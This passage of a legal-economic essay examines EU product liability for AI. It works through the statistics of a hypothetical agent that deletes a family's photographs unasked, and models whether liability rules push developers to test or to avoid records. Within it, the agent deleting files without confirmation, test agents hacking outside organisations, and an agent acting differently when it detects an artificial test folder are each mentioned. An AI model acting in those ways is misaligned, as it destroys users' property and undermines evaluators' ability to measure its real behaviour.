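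The observed rate is 2 in 6,000, or 0.033%. To find the upper limit, a statistician looks for the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing two deletions or fewer. If m is the average number of deletions to expect in 6,000 runs, that chance is approximately e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2). It equals 5% when m is about 6.3, and 6.3 divided by 6,000 is about 0.105%. The one-sided 95% upper limit is therefore about one deletion in 950 tasks, compared with an observed rate of one in 3,000. (The 3/n rule doesn't apply here because it is only for tests with no failures.)

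The laboratory's result fits the developer's figure but can't confirm it. At a rate of one in 3,000, there is a 61% chance of seeing no deletions in 1,500 tasks. On its own, the laboratory's test is consistent with a rate of up to 0.2%.

Which figure matters more depends on who has to prove what. Suppose the court decides that the public is entitled to expect no more than one unrequested deletion in 1,000 tasks. On the excessive difficulty route, the mother has to show that a defect is likely, which is hard when the observed rate is a third of that threshold. The logs also make it hard for her to argue that proving a defect is excessively difficult.

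If a presumption has already arisen, the developer has to prove that the agent is safe enough. The 95% upper limit on the deletion rate is slightly above the court's threshold of one in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, there would be a 6% chance of seeing two deletions or fewer. Judges don't apply a 95% limit mechanically, so the file might or might not convince a German judge. It should convince an Irish judge, because the standard of proof is lower in Ireland.

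The claim of obvious malfunction depends on the session log. The log might show that the agent mistook the photographs for copies of their own thumbnails, the small previews a computer creates, and deleted them without displaying the confirmation message. The 5,998 runs without an unrequested deletion would then be of little use to the developer, just as years of normal operation don't excuse a fridge that explodes. The mother would probably win on this claim even if the developer's statistics defeated her alternative claim.

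A different log could have defeated the claim by showing that she had approved a list of the 21,000 files, or that a backup program deleted them after the agent had finished. The full file therefore gives the developer a fair chance on one route, but its value on the other depends on what happened that evening.

#### Replaying the instruction

The court's expert now rebuilds the folder and gives the same version of the agent the logged instruction 500 times.

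If the agent deletes the photographs in 40 replays, the rate is 8%, with a plausible range of about 6% to 11%. That is 240 times the rate in the developer's test. Most likely, the 6,000 tasks included very few folders like the family's, so the low average hid a serious weakness. The mother could then prove the defect directly, without a presumption. The developer would also struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, since anyone could have found it by repeating an ordinary request.

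If the agent deletes nothing in 500 replays, that rules out a weakness of that size. Even a failure that occurred once in every 100 replays would have had a more than 99% chance of appearing. The upper limit on the failure rate is 0.6%, so the replays can't confirm the much lower rate from the 6,000 runs, but they suggest that the mother's request was no more dangerous than others. On the excessive difficulty route, that supports the developer's argument that a defect is unlikely.

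The same result could hurt the developer if the claimant alleges an obvious malfunction. Because the agent never deleted the photographs in 500 replays, the original deletion looks like a malfunction. This would weaken any argument by the developer that the agent reasonably understood the vague request to "free some space" as permission to delete them.

#### What the full file can't settle

The replay may not match the original event. The photographs are gone, so the expert has to rebuild the folder from file names, sizes and whatever the recovery firm rescued. If the mistake depended on a damaged image that no longer exists, the agent might delete nothing in 500 replays simply because that image is missing. The agent might also detect that the folder is artificial and act more cautiously.

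The deletion rate also depends on where the replays start. The expert began with the mother's instruction, whereas Anthropic began its replays just before the destructive action. If the expert had started after the agent mistook the photographs for copies, the agent might have deleted them in half the replays. Both results could be correct, because the first measures how often the request leads to a deletion and the second measures how often the agent fails to correct a mistake it has already made. The first is closer to the risk the family took when they used the agent, but the second could show that the confirmation message doesn't work.

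The file also might not explain why the agent confused photographs with thumbnails. *Liability regimes in the age of AI*, a paper by European Commission researchers, concludes that proving causation could still be very difficult for an expert even when a cooperative defendant hands over documentation, training data and logs. That conclusion concerns robots and drones that cause physical harm. In the photo case, the expert can measure how often the mistake happens without explaining it, and that measurement may be all the court needs. An explanation would matter more if the developer blamed another company's component.

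The hardest question is whether one unrequested deletion in 3,000 tasks is safe enough. If families give the agent a million such tasks a year, that rate would produce about 330 incidents, or about 1,050 at the upper limit. No test can establish how many incidents the public should accept. German courts also consider whether a safer design was available, and sending deleted files to the recycle bin would have made most of these losses reversible at almost no cost. If the court's expert points this out, the judge may well decide that one in 3,000 is too many.

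## Will the rules make developers test more, or write down less?

A developer deciding whether to build a file like the full one in the photo case will ask whether it would be worse off knowing about a flaw than not knowing.

### Why liability should encourage testing

A developer that pays for the harm its product causes can save money by finding dangerous flaws early. The economist Shavell analysed this incentive formally in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises his result as showing that strict liability leads companies to learn as much about their risks as is best for society, and then to take the right amount of care.

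A developer compares the cost of a test with the cost of the accidents it would prevent. If the developer has to pay for those accidents itself, it will run the tests that are worth their cost to society. Strict liability holds a developer liable however careful it was, but on this view that doesn't matter, because a careful developer faces fewer claims. Under a negligence rule, a company that meets the standard of care isn't liable, and Kaplow and Shavell argue that this can even make companies investigate too much.

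Gerhard Wagner, the law professor who advised the German parliament on the bill, applies similar reasoning to software. In *Next Generation EU Product Liability* (Wagner, 2024), he argues that AI manufacturers choose a product's safety features and behaviour, so they should bear the full cost of its accidents. Widespread harm could also cost a manufacturer more under the 2024 Directive, because member states can no longer cap its total liability. Germany's cap was 85 million euros. In *Liability Rules for the Digital Age* (Wagner, 2022), he notes that such caps never mattered in practice, but a flaw in an AI model with millions of users could have changed that.

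Testing can also produce evidence for rebuttal and may lower the developer's insurance premium. But a rule that makes developers pay damages more often does not necessarily make them test more. Li and Faure (2024), in *The Revised Product Liability Directive*, consider both deterrence and risk shifting in their economic analysis of the reform. A rule can shift risk to developers without giving them more reason to be careful. If a developer would lose a suit whether or not it had tested, the injured family is better off, but the developer has no extra reason to test.

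### Why ignorance can pay

Shavell's result depends on developers paying for the harm they cause. But a claimant has to prove her case, and the best proof may be a test the developer ran. If the developer never ran that test, there is no record for her to find.

Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, made this argument about chemicals in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). She explains that victims of diseases such as cancer need scientific research linking the product to their illness before they can sue. Manufacturers are best placed to do that research, but it may give claimants' lawyers the missing evidence. If manufacturers don't do it, probably nobody will, and they can generally avoid liability. She argues that courts made this worse by offering no reliable immunity to manufacturers with exemplary testing programmes.

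The 2024 Directive only partly solves this problem. A court can presume a defect if a developer withholds relevant evidence, but a developer that never tested has no test results to withhold. The presumption therefore discourages developers from hiding records but doesn't directly encourage them to create any.

Disclosure is less of a risk for European developers than for American ones. Gerhard Wagner considers worries about American-style discovery unfounded, because claimants must first show that their claim is plausible, and the loser usually pays the winner's legal costs. CMS is more concerned and compares the duty to present evidence intelligibly with American discovery. In any case, the largest AI developers are American, so American claimants can already obtain their records.

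### A worked example

Suppose a developer can pay €0.2 million to test its product for a dangerous flaw. There is a 30% chance that the flaw exists, and the test finds an existing flaw 80% of the time. An unrepaired flaw causes €5 million of harm. Claimants have a 50% chance of winning if the developer has no record of the flaw and a 90% chance if it has one. (All the figures are invented, and the example ignores legal fees and lost sales.)

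If the developer doesn't test, its expected cost is 0.3 × 5 × 0.5, or €0.75 million.

If the developer tests, there is a 24% chance that it finds a flaw and a 6% chance that it misses one. Suppose a repair costs €0.5 million. The developer then pays €0.2 million for the test, an average of €0.12 million for repairs (0.24 × 0.5), and an average of €0.15 million for missed flaws (0.06 × 5 × 0.5). The total is €0.47 million, so testing is cheaper.

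If a repair costs €6 million instead, the developer would rather pay claimants than repair the flaw, but the test has left a record. On average, it pays €0.2 million for the test, €1.08 million (0.24 × 5 × 0.9) for the flaw it knows about, and €0.15 million for the flaw it misses. The total is €1.43 million, almost twice what it would pay if it didn't test.

The developer could also run the test without recording the result. If claimants never learned of the result, their chance of winning would stay at 50% and the total cost would fall to €0.95 million. Not testing would still be cheaper, but keeping no record would save €0.48 million compared with keeping one.

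#### Adding a presumption

Suppose a presumption of defectiveness raises claimants' chance of winning without a record to 90%. Not testing now costs the developer 0.3 × 5 × 0.9, or €1.35 million. Testing without repairing costs 0.2 + 1.08 + 0.27, or €1.55 million. Claimants are now equally likely to win whether or not the developer writes down the result, so the developer no longer gains anything by leaving it unwritten.

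Not testing still costs the developer €0.2 million less than testing, which is exactly the price of the test. To close the gap, the test would have to save the developer that much in court. A bad result won't help the developer there, so the saving has to come from cases in which the test finds nothing wrong.

One such case is a missed flaw, which puts an average of 0.06 × 5 = €0.3 million at stake. If clean results helped only there, they would have to cut the claimants' chance of winning from 90% to about 23%. But people may also blame a product that has no flaw. If such a product has a 10% chance of attracting a €5 million claim, another 0.7 × 0.1 × 5 = €0.35 million is at stake, and clean results would then only have to cut the claimants' chance to about 59%.

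The record would have to help the developer win roughly one in three of the suits it would otherwise lose. That seems achievable in Ireland but is harder in Germany, where the standard of proof is higher. Part of the saving would also come from denying compensation to people who were injured by a missed flaw, because the court sees the same clean record whether or not such a flaw caused the injury.

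#### When repair costs lie in between

A €6 million repair is an extreme case, since it costs more than the €5 million of harm it prevents. If the flaw causes no other harm, society gains nothing from the repair either. But if the flaw also causes €3 million of harm that the Directive doesn't cover, such as losses to businesses, testing and repairing would cost society €2.12 million on average, against €2.4 million for doing nothing. The developer would still choose not to test.

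The presumption matters most for flaws that are expensive but worth repairing. This table shows how much a repair can cost before the developer would rather not test. It leaves out any value the test has as rebuttal evidence.

| Claimants' chance of winning without a record | Cost of not testing | Testing pays if a repair costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | €0.75 million | €1.67 million |
| 70% | €1.05 million | €2.67 million |
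| 90% | €1.35 million | €3.67 million |
| 100%, with or without a record | €1.50 million | €4.17 million |

The last row shows the situation in Shavell's analysis, where the developer pays for all the harm. Its limit of €4.17 million is also the point where testing stops being worthwhile for society. In the first row, a developer facing a €3 million repair would not test, even though society would gain from the test. With a presumption, it would test and repair.

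The 70% row may be the most realistic, because some claimants won't manage to prove a triggering fact.

Developers also rarely know in advance how much a repair will cost. Suppose it is equally likely to be €0.5 million or €6 million. Without a presumption, testing costs €0.95 million on average and not testing costs €0.75 million, so the developer doesn't test. With the presumption, testing costs €1.07 million and not testing costs €1.35 million, so the developer tests, even though it might discover a flaw it won't repair.

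### How AI differs from chemicals

Several features of AI weaken the argument for choosing ignorance. Wendy Wagner accepts that her argument may not apply to harm that appears immediately, because its cause is usually much easier to prove. A family whose photographs vanish while an agent is tidying the folder doesn't need a scientific study to show that the agent caused the loss. But the man who became depressed after eight months with a companion chatbot is in a position much more like that of the toxic chemical victims Wagner describes.

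Developers can also answer questions about AI that would be too expensive to answer about a chemical. Wagner separates uncertainty that science cannot resolve from uncertainty that remains only because nobody has paid for the research. She cites a calculation that researchers would have to dose three million laboratory animals, and keep another three million for comparison, to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes fewer than one case of cancer in a million. (This is the rule of three again.) Nobody will ever run that experiment, but a developer could put three million questions to a chatbot. Paying for more research could therefore remove much of the uncertainty about AI, although finding out whether a chatbot makes people depressed, for example, still requires research on humans.

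A developer that skips a test can't be sure that nobody else will run it, because outsiders can test AI too. Gray Swan and UK AISI have both published unfavourable results about models they did not build, and a claimant's expert can test a chatbot that is still online.

AI companies also have commercial reasons to test, since they want to know what their models can do. A large developer is therefore unlikely to avoid testing altogether. It is more likely to skip particular questions, such as what happens to lonely users after several months. It might also test for a danger and leave the results out of its system card. The Raines' use of OpenAI's published scores gives other developers a reason to withhold theirs, even though outsiders could examine OpenAI's results only because it published them.

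### Evidence from other industries

The best-known evidence that companies leave risks unexamined comes from the chemical industry. Wendy Wagner wrote in 1997 that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of chemicals in commerce. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) reported that the simplest safety facts were missing for most of the important chemicals sold in the United States.

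These figures show that testing was rare, but not that liability was the reason. Wagner also blames failures in the market and in regulation, and notes that nobody seemed to have measured how liability rules affected testing for slow-acting harm. Companies may have skipped tests because they cost money and no regulator required them. In later work, Wagner (2004) similarly argues that existing laws fail to make companies assess the harm they may cause, and penalise those that do by regulating them further.

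Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, describes how some firms go beyond staying silent and manipulate the scientific record about their own products. She argues that this can be cheaper than giving up a profitable but harmful activity. Building on legal scholar Alexandra Lahav's idea of a "knowledge remedy", she wants courts to be able to make large companies investigate the widespread harm they may be causing.

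Meta faced similar accusations in 2025. In September, two former Meta researchers told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research into harm to children using its virtual-reality headsets. Meta denied this and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since 2022. In November, a court filing by American school districts alleged that Meta had halted a study in 2020 after unwelcome early results. People who stopped using Facebook for a week had reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed.

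These are allegations, and fear of regulators or bad publicity could explain such conduct just as well as fear of lawsuits. The dispute over the halted study still illustrates the incentive, because Meta commissioned the study and it became evidence against the company. Another company's lawyers could conclude that it would have been safer never to start the study, or that stopping a study halfway looks worse than finishing it.

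Liability has sometimes led to more research. From the mid-1980s, American anaesthetists studied insurers' files on malpractice claims to find out how patients were injured. The findings supported closer monitoring of patients' oxygen levels during operations. But a professional society ran the project and pooled cases from many doctors, so no doctor had to publish a record of their own mistakes.

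The evidence is mixed, and none of it comes from a system with the presumptions in Article 10. It suggests companies are most likely to avoid research when harm is slow to appear, outsiders can't easily study it, and the results would link the harm to one company.

### Will insurers demand tests?

Insurance can weaken the incentive to test because the insurer pays for the accident. Some early supporters of strict product liability accepted that. Gerhard Wagner writes that the California judge Roger Traynor argued in 1944 that manufacturers could insure against injuries and spread the cost among all their customers through higher prices. This ensures that victims are compensated, but if every developer pays the same premium, none saves money on insurance by finding a flaw.

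Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite evidence from other professions that insurance can absorb almost the whole cost of liability. American doctors rarely pay malpractice claims themselves, and one study found only thirteen cases in 25 years in which outside company directors had to pay personally. Insurers commonly renew policies every year, so they can restore some of the incentive to take care by raising premiums after a claim.

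Insurance can also make a company reluctant to learn about its own risks. Suppose a start-up's product is equally likely to be dangerous, with expected claims of €900,000 a year, or fairly safe, with expected claims of €100,000. If nobody knows which, an insurer that makes no profit would charge the average, €500,000. If a test shows which it is and the insurer sees the result, the premium becomes €900,000 or €100,000.

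Suppose the start-up could use a bad result to improve the product and bring the higher premium down to €700,000. Its average premium would then be €400,000, so testing would save money on average. But it would face an even chance of a €700,000 premium, which might bankrupt it. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this classification risk, and they show that it can make a cautious company turn down even free information. A large developer that can absorb the higher premium has much less reason to avoid testing.

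An insurer could avoid this problem by giving a discount for running an agreed test, whatever the result, and promising not to raise the premium while the developer repairs any flaw. It could also refuse to cover untested products. American motor insurers go further and fund an institute that crash-tests cars and publishes the results. A similar institute for AI would give courts comparable figures for competing products.

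None of this helps if the developer has neither insurance nor enough money to pay. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, which Shavell's survey *liability for accidents* (2008) covers. If the developer in the worked example had only €1 million, it could lose no more than that. Without a presumption, skipping the test would cost it an average of €0.15 million, less than the price of the test. Small companies that adapt other developers' models may therefore respond least to the new rules, unless the law or their customers make them buy insurance.

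### Records that developers make for other reasons

Liability is only one reason to keep records. The AI Act already requires evaluations of the most powerful models, and its record-keeping duties for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027. A developer that has to pay for a test anyway saves no money by staying ignorant of the result, so it only has to decide what to do with it.

The external auditors promised under the White House accord of September 2026 may create further records. An outside auditor makes it harder for a company to avoid awkward questions. For instance, an auditor might notice that a developer tests its companion chatbot only in short conversations, and say so in a report that a European claimant could later request.

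However, the companies choose and pay their own auditors. A developer worried about lawsuits could ask for a narrow review of its internal controls, or for a long conversation followed by a short report. The accord will improve the evidence in product liability suits more if the standards due in January require auditors to record which tests they examined and which they found missing. The accord also covers only six companies, which leaves out most businesses that sell AI products in Europe.

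Customers may have as much influence as auditors. A hospital buying a medicines assistant can demand the test results before signing the contract, and a developer that has none may lose the sale. Families who download an agent for their laptop don't have that bargaining power.

### The debate over new liability rules

In an October 2026 debate about a global framework for AI, members of the European Parliament disagreed about whether the EU needs liability rules specifically for AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. She compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which everyone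 expects the manufacturer to pay.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who led Parliament's work on the amendments that delayed parts of the AI Act, opposed new rules, arguing that the Act already gives the EU a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has also said that the Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents, according to Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

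The 2024 Directive already treats a newly released AI system much like a charger, so the charger comparison understates existing protection. The stronger argument for new rules is that the Directive leaves out some harms, such as discrimination, purely financial losses and damage to businesses. Harm to the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents hacked during tests is an example. Kokalari's answer doesn't address this gap, because the AI Act lets regulators fine a developer but doesn't compensate the people the developer harms.

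The centre-right is divided on the issue. Kai Zenner, who works for the centre-right MEP Axel Voss but was giving his own opinion, argues in an essay for CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, that the withdrawal was a mistake. He expects developers to use contracts to shift liability to the small companies that adopt their models. He thinks clear rules would make the uncertain liability risk something insurers can price. Gerhard Wagner wrote in 2024 that it was hard to see an urgent need for the old proposal. He argued that it would have added almost nothing to the Product Liability Directive for injuries and damage to private property.

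The two kinds of liability would give developers different reasons to test. The withdrawn proposal was based on fault, so a developer could have defended itself by showing that it had tested carefully. Under the 2024 Directive, evidence of careful testing helps only if it shows something about the product. A fault-based law alongside the Directive would therefore give developers another reason to keep records of their diligence.

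Van Sparrentak's proposal could discourage testing, because liability for harm during testing would make tests more expensive. If the test in the worked example had a 2% chance of causing €5 million of damage to outsiders, liability would add €0.1 million to its expected cost. Without a presumption, the developer would then test only if a repair cost less than €1.25 million, instead of €1.67 million. This added cost doesn't justify exempting developers from liability for harm to outsiders, since they can often prevent the damage by cutting off a test's internet access, but it suggests that such a law should leave contained tests alone.

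### Should tested products get legal protection?

Another way to encourage testing is to offer developers some legal protection in return. The original version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have given developers a defence in some injury suits if an approved independent body had certified their model. The RISE Act, a US federal bill proposed the same year, would have protected developers from some suits over AI tools used by professionals such as doctors if they published certain information about their models.

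A member state could not offer such immunity against claims under the 2024 Directive, because Article 3 bars more lenient national rules. The EU would have to amend the Directive to allow it. Gerhard Wagner's objection to a broad defence for companies that comply with regulations would apply here too. He considers such a defence particularly unsuitable for new technologies whose risks are still unknown, and points out that the AI Act's requirements are general and mostly procedural.

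A narrower option would protect the test results instead of the product. Courts could refuse to admit a bad result as proof of a defect if the developer had found it through an approved test. In a related rule, EU aviation law restricts the use of accident investigators' records for purposes other than the investigation, so that people will speak openly to investigators.

In the worked example, this protection would encourage testing when the developer doesn't know how much a repair will cost. If the repair is equally likely to cost €0.5 million or €6 million, and there is no presumption, protecting bad results cuts the average cost of testing from €0.95 million to €0.71 million. That is just below the €0.75 million cost of not testing, so the developer would test.

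But protection would also weaken the incentive to repair. If claimants can use the record, a developer that knows of a flaw expects to pay €4.5 million if it does nothing, so it will make any repair that costs less. If claimants can't use the record, it expects to pay only €2.5 million, so it would knowingly leave a flaw that costs €3 million to repair in the product. The presumption is the better tool in this example, because it makes testing worthwhile without reducing the cost of leaving a known flaw alone. If lawmakers do protect test results, they could limit the protection to flaws that the developer repairs or warns users about within a fixed time.

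Full immunity for tested products would also let the developer profit from a bad test. Suppose a repair costs €2 million and a tested product is exempt from claims over any flaw the test misses. The developer pays an average of €0.68 million for testing and repairs with the original test, which finds 80% of flaws, but only €0.32 million with an equally expensive test that finds 20%. Any law that rewards developers for testing would therefore have to let someone else choose the test.
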